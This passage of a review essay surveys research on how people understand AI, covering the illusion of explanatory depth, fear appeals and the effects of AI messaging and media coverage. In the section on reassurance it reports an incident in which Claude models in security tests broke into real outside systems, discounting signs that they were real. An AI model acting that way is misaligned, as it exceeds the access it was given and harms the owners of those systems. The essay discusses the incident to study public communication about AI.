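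A chatbot's text box is like the picture of the whole device because it shows what the product does but hides the tokens, probabilities and search results behind each reply. Zemla and Corral tested only physical devices, but their result is a reason to expect that regular users will overrate their understanding of chatbots.

### How much of the drop comes from explaining

People who rate their understanding of something twice may give a lower rating the second time even if they haven't tried to explain it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having some participants explain one of six things while a control group copied out a description of a bedroom. Everyone rated all six things before and after. One experiment used only mechanical devices, and the next also included natural phenomena and economic questions.

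| | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices: the one they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Devices: the other five | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Devices: control group | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| Mixed subjects: the one they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Mixed subjects: the other five | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| Mixed subjects: control group | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

The control group's ratings fell about half as much as ratings for the explained device in the first experiment, and about 70% as much in the second. So a good part of the classic result may come from people rating their understanding twice. Ratings for explained items also fell much less than in the original studies, by 0.11 to 0.20 standard deviations across three experiments.

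More surprisingly, people also lowered their ratings of how well they understood things they had not explained. After trying to explain how a zip works, they felt less sure that they knew how snow forms. Wilson objects in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that Meyers and colleagues put all the second ratings on one page, which may have encouraged people to compare the items. But her own experiment, which used a different design, also found that ratings fell for devices people had not explained.

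This makes the drop harder to interpret as better calibration. If explaining a chatbot showed people exactly which parts they did not know, their ratings of other subjects should not change. A general loss of confidence could lead them to underrate things they understand well. Researchers cannot tell from these ratings whether people became more accurate about themselves unless they also test what people know.

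### Explaining a policy did not reliably moderate views

For a time, it seemed that exposing this illusion could calm political arguments. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After participants explained how two of the policies would work, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

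People's opinions also became more moderate after they tried to explain how a policy works. Fernbach and colleagues measured how far each person's support was from the midpoint of a 7-point scale, so a person strongly for or against a policy scored 3 and a neutral person scored 0. Among people who gave their position both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. In a second experiment, some participants listed reasons for their position instead, which reduced their self-rated understanding less than explaining the mechanism did. Fernbach and colleagues suggested that people can list reasons by appealing to a value or a feeling, whereas explaining a mechanism forces them to confront what they don't know.

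The moderation was small, and later experiments did not reproduce it. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, compared with 112 in the original analysis. They also repeated the third experiment, with 343 people. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions were no less extreme. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found more extreme positions when people set out their understanding. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, in *I Know That I Know Nothing*, predicted a reduction in prejudice towards people with different views in their first experiment, with 296 participants, but did not find one.

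Only the fall in self-rated understanding has held up, though it is smaller than it first seemed and partly an effect of people rating themselves twice. Someone who finds they cannot explain how a licensing scheme for AI models would work may admit this and still support or oppose it just as strongly. That can be reasonable, because a person can have good reasons for wanting a regulator, such as distrust of companies that test their own products, without knowing how its inspections would run.

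Feeling ignorant may still make people more willing to listen to experts. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues found that people normally gave economists' views on economic issues no more weight than the general public's. After failing to explain something, they moved further towards the economists' views. What they had failed to explain made little difference, and could be as unrelated to economics as how a helicopter takes off. This effect could help with questions about AI that specialists agree on, such as whether a chatbot's weights change during a conversation, but would be less useful for forecasts on which they disagree.

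### Easy texts and skilled performers

Explainers that are easy to follow can make people overconfident. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues reported in 2017 that laypeople who read popular science articles agreed more with the articles' claims, and were more confident in their judgement of those claims, than laypeople who read articles written for experts. The readers of popular articles were also more willing to judge the claims without an expert's help. In earlier work by Scharrer's group, summarised in *Gaining insight through explaining?* (2021), people judged themselves more competent after reading an easy version of complex information, even though the information was fictitious.

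Some of the confidence readers gain from a popular article is justified, because people learn more from a text they can follow than from one full of jargon. It becomes a problem when they apply that confidence to harder questions. Someone who has read a clear account of how language models predict words might feel able to judge whether a company's safety tests are adequate, even though that judgment depends on details the article left out.

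A lecturer's delivery can have a similar effect. *Gaining insight through explaining?* also describes an experiment in which students got the same information from either a fluent video lecture or a halting one. Both groups learned the same amount, but those who had watched the fluent lecturer thought they had learned more. An explainer about AI with a polished narrator could therefore earn better ratings than one with a clumsy narrator, even if viewers learned no more from it.

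Watching a skill can make people think they have acquired it. In 2018 Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien reported six experiments on skills such as pulling a tablecloth from under dishes, throwing darts and doing the moonwalk. The more often people watched someone else perform, the better they expected to do themselves, but their performance did not improve. Repeated viewing let them memorise the steps without learning how the steps feel. When people who had watched juggling then held the pins themselves, they became more modest about their progress. Zemla and Corral mention a case in which viewers became more confident that they could land a plane safely after watching a video of a pilot landing one, though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

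The skills tested were mostly physical, and nobody can learn those just by watching. Viewers can learn facts and reasoning from a video, so the results apply better to demonstrations of AI than to explanations of it. A person who watches an expert direct an AI agent through a long programming job may remember every instruction and still not notice when their own agent goes wrong.

### Confidence after learning about AI

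*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* gives a direct example of rising confidence. In Chen and colleagues' first study, participants rated the mental capacities of language models and then said how confident they were in those ratings. People who had watched any of the three videos averaged 4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for people who had watched none.

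Chen and colleagues conclude that information can raise confidence whatever its content. The 4.95 is an average across all three groups, so it doesn't establish that each video had the same effect. But viewers of the companion video credited models with more of a mind than other viewers did. Unless the rise in confidence came entirely from one group, at least some viewers must have become more confident without becoming more accurate. Chen and colleagues could not measure whether confidence matched accuracy, because many of the 40 ratings have no agreed right answer.

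The videos also raised people's confidence that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. It averaged 5.39 after the tool video, 5.15 after the machine video and 4.70 with no video. The tool video included tips that gave viewers some reason to feel more capable, but the machine video raised confidence by about two-thirds as much without them. None of the videos detectably changed how well people thought they could learn to modify a model by writing code.

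Explanations of single predictions raise the same problem. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts meant to explain an AI system's decisions, with and without a text about the chart written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on 5-point scales. The increases were largest among people with the least experience of such charts. A further analysis suggested that people trusted the system more partly because they felt they understood it.

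Truss and colleagues point out that they did not measure people's mental models objectively. The text may have helped people read the charts correctly, or it may have been easier to read and made them feel they understood. A fluent text containing a mistake might have raised the ratings just as much. If trust depends on felt understanding, such a text could make people trust a system because of something false.

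Easy access to answers may add to the illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* cites research in which people believed they understood things better when they could look them up, for instance on the internet. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that AI could make this worse as it supplies answers more smoothly, especially when users mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. The essay does not test this prediction experimentally.

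The clearest measurements of calibration with AI compare how well people think they performed with how well they did. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser* (2025), Fernandes, Welsch and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those with higher AI literacy scores judged their performance less accurately. This correlation can't show that learning about AI made anyone overconfident, but it is evidence against assuming that knowledgeable users will notice when AI has misled them.

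That experiment did not test whether people understood how the AI worked. To measure how well people's confidence matches their understanding of how the AI works, researchers would need to ask them for predictions about new cases and a confidence rating for each, as in the invented example of Mia and Tom.

### Possible remedies and their cost

Asking people to explain what they have read is an obvious remedy, and *Gaining insight through explaining?* tested it with a news article about AI. The 155 participants read how researchers had trained an algorithm to spot comma-shaped clouds, a possible sign of severe weather, in satellite images. About half then wrote an explanation for an imaginary acquaintance. Their sessions averaged about 17 minutes, compared with 13 for those who only read.

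Both groups rated their knowledge higher after reading than before, and the extra four minutes made no detectable difference to the ratings. The people who wrote explanations reported relying somewhat more on their own judgement, though with so many outcomes tested this could be chance. The higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, because everyone had just learned something, and both groups still thought experts knew much more than they did.

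Explaining may not have helped because the task let participants write what they liked. Most summarised the article in a few sentences, averaging 57 words, and a summary exposes few gaps in understanding. Meyers and colleagues, by contrast, told people to state precisely how each step causes the next. An explainer about chatbots could ask readers to do the same for a reply, from the question to the final word, but many readers at home would probably skip a writing task that takes several minutes.

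Thinking through an explanation is quicker than writing it down. Wilson cites a 2016 study by Johnson and colleagues in which this also lowered self-ratings, but by less than writing did. Her own second experiment suggests that the effect of writing can last. People's self-ratings were still partly reduced a week later, including for devices they had not seen before, though this does not show that they knew more.

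Short questions about the mechanism require even less attention. In their second experiment, Zemla and Corral replaced the pictures with true-or-false questions, some about how devices work inside and some about what they do. People who answered the questions about mechanisms rated their understanding of devices lower, although nobody told them which answers were right. An AI explainer could open with a question such as "Does correcting a chatbot change what it tells other users?" Asking readers to predict the answer and then giving it would also reveal a confident but mistaken theory. Researchers have used predictions to measure understanding of AI, as Martens and colleagues did with credit decisions, but those studies did not test whether predicting helped people judge their own understanding more accurately.

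Some evidence from outside AI supports giving people feedback on their confidence. Wilson describes a 2019 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which some participants learned how well their confidence matched their accuracy, while others learned only their accuracy. The first group became better at judging their own performance, even on a different kind of task. An explainer would need several questions, each with a confidence rating, to give such feedback, because one answer is almost no evidence of calibration. This is easy enough on a web page or in a classroom but hard in a documentary.

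An article can state what is not known in a sentence or two, but readers may not remember it. The weather article said that the algorithm detected comma-shaped clouds with 99% accuracy but predicted severe weather with only 64%. Only eight of the 79 people who wrote explanations mentioned any scientific uncertainty or that they were relying on a single article. One of the eight ended with "I do not know much more about it." Most of the others described a system that simply recognises the pattern and warns people in time. Making a limit the answer to a question, rather than leaving it as a figure in the text, might help readers remember it, but this experiment did not test that.

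## Experiments on fear, reassurance and the sense of control

Health campaigners have argued for decades over whether frightening people makes them act or look away. AI campaigners now have the same argument. Some warn of human extinction, while others think such warnings leave people feeling helpless. Researchers have studied health messages far more than messages about AI, and their work includes a theory of when fear should lead to action.

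### When fear leads to action

The communication researcher Kim Witte set out the standard theory, the extended parallel process model, in 1992. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains it, frightened people can try to control either the danger or their fear. They try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, if they believe that a response would work and that they can carry it out. Otherwise, they try to control the fear by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message.

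Researchers call the belief that a response works "response efficacy" and the belief that one can carry it out "self-efficacy". A warning that scammers use AI to imitate relatives' voices can support both beliefs, because a family can agree on a password the same evening. A warning that AI may escape human control is harder to pair with a response, because the usual proposals are laws and treaties, which no one can put in place alone. People therefore also need to believe that their society can act.

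Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found, roughly as the model predicts, that strong fear messages changed behaviour most when they came with high efficacy and provoked the most defensiveness when they came with low efficacy.

A larger review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), gave more support to frightening messages, finding that they generally worked. It combined 248 samples from experiments conducted between 1962 and 2014, with over 27,000 people. The messages did not backfire even when they lacked a statement about efficacy, though the theory suggests they should. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that the team could not identify any circumstances in which such messages backfired.

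Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked at the two kinds of efficacy separately, in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Frightening messages influenced intentions and behaviour more when they stated that the recommended response works, for example that a vaccine is the best protection against tetanus. Telling people that they were able to carry out the response made no detectable difference, perhaps because most people already know how to get a vaccination. Few people know how to influence AI policy, so this second result may not apply to messages about AI.

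Researchers still disagree about fear messages. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. One reason for doubt is that many studies measure only people's intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding fear to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got the vaccine.

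This research also leaves open whether alarm causes fatalism. In Witte's model, weak efficacy beliefs explain why some frightened people turn away, but the model does not include an effect of fear on those beliefs. To test for one, researchers would have to measure efficacy beliefs after the message, but the meta-analyses measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A message could raise the average intention to act and still convince a minority that nothing would help.

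Climate change is a closer comparison than tetanus because, as with AI, nobody can remove the threat alone. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) cites Homar and Cvelbar's 2021 review of 47 studies, which found that attitudes and other self-reports responded more strongly to messages about environmental harm than to messages about gains. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 climate interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Rather than paralysing people, gloomy facts chosen to stir negative emotions raised their willingness to share climate information, an easy action, by about 12%, more than any other intervention did. But none of the 11 interventions got people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several reduced it.

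### Extinction warnings and present harms

Another objection to extinction warnings is that they distract people from what AI is already doing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about extinction and catastrophe. A second group read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that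 the sets would differ only in content.

The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28* (first) | +0.25* |
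| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occurred | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made catastrophe seem more possible but did not consistently make present harms seem less serious. Only the fall of 0.42 favours the distraction theory, but it narrowly missed significance and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

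Reading five headlines once is much less exposure than years of news coverage. Extinction warnings could also take up institutions' time without reducing people's worry about other harms. A parliamentary committee that spends its morning on extinction, for example, has less time for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between these two effects, and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considers policy and public debate, and finds the distraction argument largely unsupported there too. Attention to present harms has not fallen, and in some cases it has grown alongside talk of extinction.

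Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including support for regulation, feelings about AI and how powerful people thought it was, but they did not measure whether people thought anything could be done.

### Which risks people say would move them

Messages about extinction did badly when campaigners compared them with messages on other themes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling.

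Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well, those about inequality and mental health scored lower, and those about extinction scored lowest. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages but can't show that any of them works. Participants had to choose a most compelling message each time, whether all 18 would have persuaded them to sign a petition about AI or none would. The study also had no control group, so the result doesn't support the claim that extinction messages put people off. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score partly by people's tendency to become defensive when reminded of death, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

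People in their discussion groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to their own job with political action, a pattern the ranking doesn't show. They often thought it was up to them to retrain, which in Witte's terms is a response within their reach, though a private one. A frightening story about AI and employment might therefore lead people to take evening classes but not to write to a politician.

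The team's goal also differs from an educator's. Several members work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues that public pressure over everyday harms could lead to rules that also guard against catastrophe. It recommends vivid cases, such as the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, but acknowledges that such cases can make an outcome seem more common than it is. Readers of the article about failing farms made this mistake. A campaigner may accept this error to get attention, but it leaves people with a less accurate picture of AI.

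### Optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a control group. The researchers recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read one of three versions of a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

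All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Among people who had read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
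| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No detectable change |

The pessimistic statement did not make its readers passive. They wanted intervention more than the control group did and were about as willing to sign. However, the statement told people both that jobs would disappear and that the politician would do something about it, so it did not test alarm without hope. Battiston and colleagues did not test a statement that AI will take most jobs whatever governments do, which would be closer to what people fear about gloomy coverage.

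The optimistic statement reduced both outcomes slightly. Economists can't yet tell whether its forecast was too rosy, so it is unclear whether its readers became complacent. The balanced statement, which is the closest to a broad overview that gives both sides, increased demand for intervention but made people less willing to sign any petition, mainly because fewer chose the optimistic one. An overview can evidently persuade people that a problem needs attention while making them less inclined to join a campaign that offers a definite answer. This seems a reasonable reaction from readers who have just learned that the future is uncertain.

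When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they could not detect any of the effects on policy preferences. Much had happened by then, including Donald Trump's election. Intentions also predicted behaviour poorly. Across all groups, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta ran an experiment on beliefs about AI's effect on the environment instead of its effect on jobs. They gave 2,142 Americans a text about either the energy that AI can save or the energy it consumes, and attributed it to a scientist or a journalist. A control group got no text. The scale for beliefs about AI's environmental impact ran from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive), and the control group averaged about 9. The text about energy savings raised the average by 21 points, and the text about energy consumption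 lowered it by 29.

Two groups of similar people thus ended up 50 points apart after reading about the same technology. Neither text was necessarily false, but each presented only some of the facts, since the positive one was about making buildings more efficient and the negative one was about AI's energy use in general. Judging which group had the more accurate view would require knowing whether AI saves more energy than it uses, which neither text addressed. One-sided material can easily produce large changes in belief, which is a good reason not to treat such changes as evidence of learning.

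The negative text raised support for regulating AI companies by about 5 points on a scale of the same length. Although the text covered only energy, it also lowered people's stated intention to use AI and made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. The positive text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. Attributing the text to a scientist rather than a journalist made little difference.

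Both texts also lowered people's ratings of how well informed they were about AI and the environment, by 4 or 5 points out of 100. This may be because the texts alerted them to a subject they hadn't thought about. Learning a few facts had a similar effect on the people who guessed climate statistics for Ranney and Clark.

An older experiment found much weaker effects. In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave 1,936 Americans a definition of AI (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). Some also read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read one saying that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity, and some read both. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one and 2.50 with neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically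 significant.

Pictures had no clear effect on their own, but they did in combination with the text. Support ranged from 2.22 among people who saw the frightening sentence with images of film villains such as the Terminator to 2.70 among those who saw the hopeful sentence with images of Alexa and Siri. Editors therefore have reason to choose illustrations carefully, though the same images might have less effect now, since few people in 2020 had used anything like today's chatbots.

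Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a plan to show 1,500 people a video lesson on how technology replaces workers, one on how it makes them more productive, or one on an unrelated economics topic. The outcomes include support for regulating AI and whether people sign up to learn new skills. The researchers planned to finish collecting data in late June 2026, and their registry entry contains no results.

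### Concern is not the same as a sense of control

These studies mostly measured how people felt about AI and what they wanted governments to do. Only the FrameWorks Institute asked directly whether people believed government action would work.

| Study | Concern, or beliefs about AI's effects | Policy support | Willingness to act | Efficacy beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Yes | Petition | No |
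| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | Ranking of messages only | No |
| Battiston and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Petition | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Using and buying AI products | No |
| Bingaman and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bottan and Preuss (planned) | Yes | Yes | Learning new skills | Not listed |
| FrameWorks Institute | Yes | Yes | Voting | Yes, but effects not published |

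Policy support is a poor measure of efficacy beliefs, since people may back a law that they expect companies to evade. A rise in policy support after an alarming message is therefore some evidence against paralysis, but little evidence of whether the message made people more fatalistic.

### The FrameWorks programme

The FrameWorks Institute's work on AI is meant to help campaigners build support for regulation and for using AI in the public interest, so the institute judges messages partly by whether they increase that support. The work began from four common ways of thinking about AI, which the institute calls "mindsets".

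People who see AI as an innovation that makes life easier have trouble noticing its harms. Those who see it as humanity's rival fear that it will take jobs and make everyone lazier, and they overlook the humans who build and run it. Those who see it as a consumer product think the main injustice is that some people can't afford it. Others believe AI itself is objective, so any harm must come from bad people misusing it, which makes rules for the whole industry seem unnecessary.

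The second mindset, that AI is an outside force, is the most relevant to fatalism because it implies that nobody is in charge of AI and that there is no obvious place to intervene. FrameWorks hoped to change this mindset by defining AI more mundanely, as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data.

FrameWorks first tested five versions of this definition in a pilot survey of 250 people. Each person rated how far they agreed with nine statements, such as that AI can develop a consciousness or that its results are always accurate, then read one version and rated the same statements again. Their answers improved overall, and FrameWorks concluded that seeing the definition was enough to improve understanding.

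The pilot can't establish that, because everyone read a definition. Some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. One of the nine statements, that AI is designed to search for patterns in data, also repeated what participants had just read. Only 21% said their understanding had changed. The pilot was better suited to comparing the definitions. The two that did best were the plain one and one that added that AI lacks human-like awareness or consciousness.

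Three survey experiments followed between July 2022 and March 2023, with 7,867 American adults in total. Participants either read one of 32 short messages for at least 30 seconds or, in the control group, went straight to the questions. FrameWorks scored their answers from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement) and, for some of the messages, published the percentage change compared with the control group.

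| Message | Statement | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| People are involved at every stage of AI (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.0% and −3.2% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
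| AI echoes the interests of powerful people | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |

These changes are small. If the control group had averaged 50 for the statement that AI doesn't need humans, a fall of 6.2% would lower the score to about 47. Only one of the two messages about human involvement had a statistically significant effect, and FrameWorks describes the other result as marginal. With 32 messages and several outcomes for each, a few differences would reach significance by chance. Most of the messages also ended with a call for rules or accountability, so they were closer to campaign leaflets than to explainers.

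The results that FrameWorks left out are more important. Its questionnaire contained 12 statements about efficacy, four each on whether the government, companies and society as a whole can reduce bias in AI. FrameWorks published no effects for these statements or for the questions about policy support. It also omitted the effect of the definition alone, although the first experiment compared two versions of the definition against no message, the comparison that the pilot lacked.

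FrameWorks' claim that its definition gives people a sense of control therefore rests on what participants said in interviews and discussion groups. It interviewed 50 people in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024, each time before and after they read some of its messages. It also ran the six discussion groups where it used the story about the health-care risk score. FrameWorks reports that some participants first argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. After reading that AI has no consciousness, they seemed reassured and talked about it as a technology humans can control.

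Conversations can reveal reasoning that a rating scale would miss, so this is useful evidence of how people connect consciousness with control. It doesn't show how common the change is or how long it lasts. Interviewees may also repeat what they have just read because they think the interviewer wants to hear it.

Nearly all of this fieldwork predates the wide use of AI agents. The surveys ended in March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. One of the messages was that humans are eventually required to interpret AI's results and put them to use in the real world. FrameWorks still recommended that wording in 2026. It fits a risk score that a doctor reads, but not an agent that runs commands for hours without waiting for anyone to interpret its output. Believing the message would make readers' picture of such agents less accurate.

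### The dispute over reassurance

FrameWorks counts it as a gain when people stop worrying about an AI takeover, because they can then concentrate on what humans control, including who supplies the data, who profits and what the law allows. This argument is stronger than an appeal to stay calm, because people who picture AI as a being with a will of its own misunderstand what it is and may see no point in regulating it. If they instead picture companies making decisions, they can think of laws that would change those decisions. In FrameWorks' interviews, people who had read about AI bias and about who controls the technology went on to suggest regulation and greater transparency.

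People who take loss of control seriously can object that FrameWorks has replaced fatalism with complacency. The reassured participants seem to have reasoned that AI can't take over because it isn't conscious, but that doesn't follow. A system can pursue a goal in ways its developers never intended without being aware of anything, much as a computer virus spreads without wanting to. Most specialists would agree with what FrameWorks told participants about consciousness, but FrameWorks reports the participants' mistaken inference from it as a success.

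People can find an AI system's behavior worrying without thinking the system is conscious. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic described how its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests in 2026. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt to hide this.

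Both sides can cite the incident. People designed the tests, made the setup mistake and decided what the models could reach, so human involvement was as extensive as FrameWorks says. A rule about how companies isolate such tests might have prevented the break-ins. But the people involved did not control what happened, and a message that equates involvement with control would lead readers to expect otherwise.

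Complacency also does harm that is hard to undo later. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, found six who argued that complacency and denial delay work on safety. They reasoned that people tend to respond only to immediate crises, by which time it may be too late. FrameWorks could reply that fear is harmful too if it draws concern away from biased software, which deserves attention today. Hoes and Gilardi's results weaken that reply, since people who read about extinction did not reliably become less concerned about present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both extinction and present harms.

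The evidence doesn't favour fear alone either. Extinction messages came last in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, and no experiment has tested whether they make people more fatalistic. The health research suggests keeping the threat in the message and adding an effective response. For AI, that could mean describing the break-ins accurately and then explaining how isolating a test properly would prevent a repeat. Such a message could give people a safeguard to ask for without promising that AI can't get out of control.

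Researchers could compare it with FrameWorks' definition by asking readers afterwards whether an AI system can do serious things that its developers did not intend, and whether better rules or engineering could make this less likely. The 2026 incident clearly shows that the answer to the first question is "yes", so a "no" would be a sign of complacency. A reader who answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second might be a fatalist.

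## Documentaries, news coverage and public events outside the laboratory

An explainer that works in an experiment still has to find an audience among people who could watch anything else.

### How often people meet AI as a subject

*What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) examined the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track them. Some 93% visited at least one page that mentioned AI, and half of that group made 60 or more such visits in the month. Most mentions were minor, such as an advertisement for an "AI-powered" product or a link to a chatbot at the side of a Facebook page.

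Only 49% opened a page that was mainly about AI or indicated an active interest in it, and those who did typically opened three. Visiting a chatbot's website was enough to count, and 13% of the whole sample did so. Just 8% opened a news article that discussed AI in any depth. Chapekis and colleagues give three examples of such articles, all of which someone could read without learning how a language model generates text: one about Nvidia's chips and the stock market, one about film stars' views on copyright, and one about a man whom a chatbot had falsely accused of a serious crime.

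The records leave out television, phone apps and personalised feeds such as TikTok's, and people may well read more about AI now than they did in early 2025. The true audience for in-depth coverage is therefore larger than 8%, but nobody knows by how much.

A small audience limits how much even an excellent explainer can improve public understanding. Suppose 8% of adults watch one, and the share of those viewers who know how a chatbot produces a reply rises by 30 percentage points. The share among all adults then rises by only 2.4 points. Now suppose a search engine puts one sentence on the subject beside its AI summaries, which 58% of the people in the browsing study saw. If just one in twenty readers learns how a chatbot works from that sentence, the share rises by 2.9 points. Nobody has tested such a sentence, but the arithmetic is a reason to try putting explanations where people will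 see them without looking for them, even if few readers learn from each one.

### What the available coverage contains

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what people would find if they looked for information about language models and health. The study used software to classify 21,773 English-language items from December 2022 to December 2024. Two of the categories were Iyengar's episodic and thematic items. Episodic items here included reports on new products as well as patients' stories, while thematic items covered the wider context. An item could be both or neither.

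| Channel | Episodic | Thematic | Explained how language models differ from older information tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 74.9% | 31.5% | Under 3% |
| Research press releases | 63.5% | 12.7% | Under 3% |
| YouTube videos | 42.9% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| TikTok videos | 61.9% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| Reddit posts | 49.8% | 6.2% | 1.1% |

The last column is the most important for public understanding, and its standard was low. An item could qualify by mentioning that a language model works with probabilities, without explaining the steps. In a sample of 100 items, the software missed some explanations that human readers found, but even if it missed half of all explanations, fewer than 6% of the news articles would have contained one.

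YouTube did much better partly because its videos are long. The median transcript had 3,228 words, compared with 898 for a news article and 228 for a TikTok video, and many of the YouTube videos were lectures or tutorials.

About 79% of news articles mentioned risks to the quality of information, such as invented facts or biased answers. Coverage that reports mistakes without explaining them is consistent with surveys showing that most Americans know AI can be wrong but far fewer know when. This doesn't prove that the coverage caused this gap, particularly because Zhou and colleagues measured what people published, not what anyone read, and counted videos equally regardless of how many people watched them.

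Tina Law, a sociologist at UC Davis, is building a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025, with transcripts, images and viewers' comments. She wants to know how the videos explain AI, whom they present as experts and how viewers respond. She has only preliminary impressions so far: some videos are educational, some are about making money with AI, some are entirely AI-generated, and some were made by AI companies such as Google. Law sees a possible conflict of interest when a company's explainer influences whether people want it regulated. She would have to test viewers to find out what they learned, because comments show only what some of them chose to write.

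### A disaster film and its audience

Researchers know more about the effects of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a climate disaster film that opened in May 2004, than about those of any film on AI. In the film, global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic and sets off a sudden new ice age.

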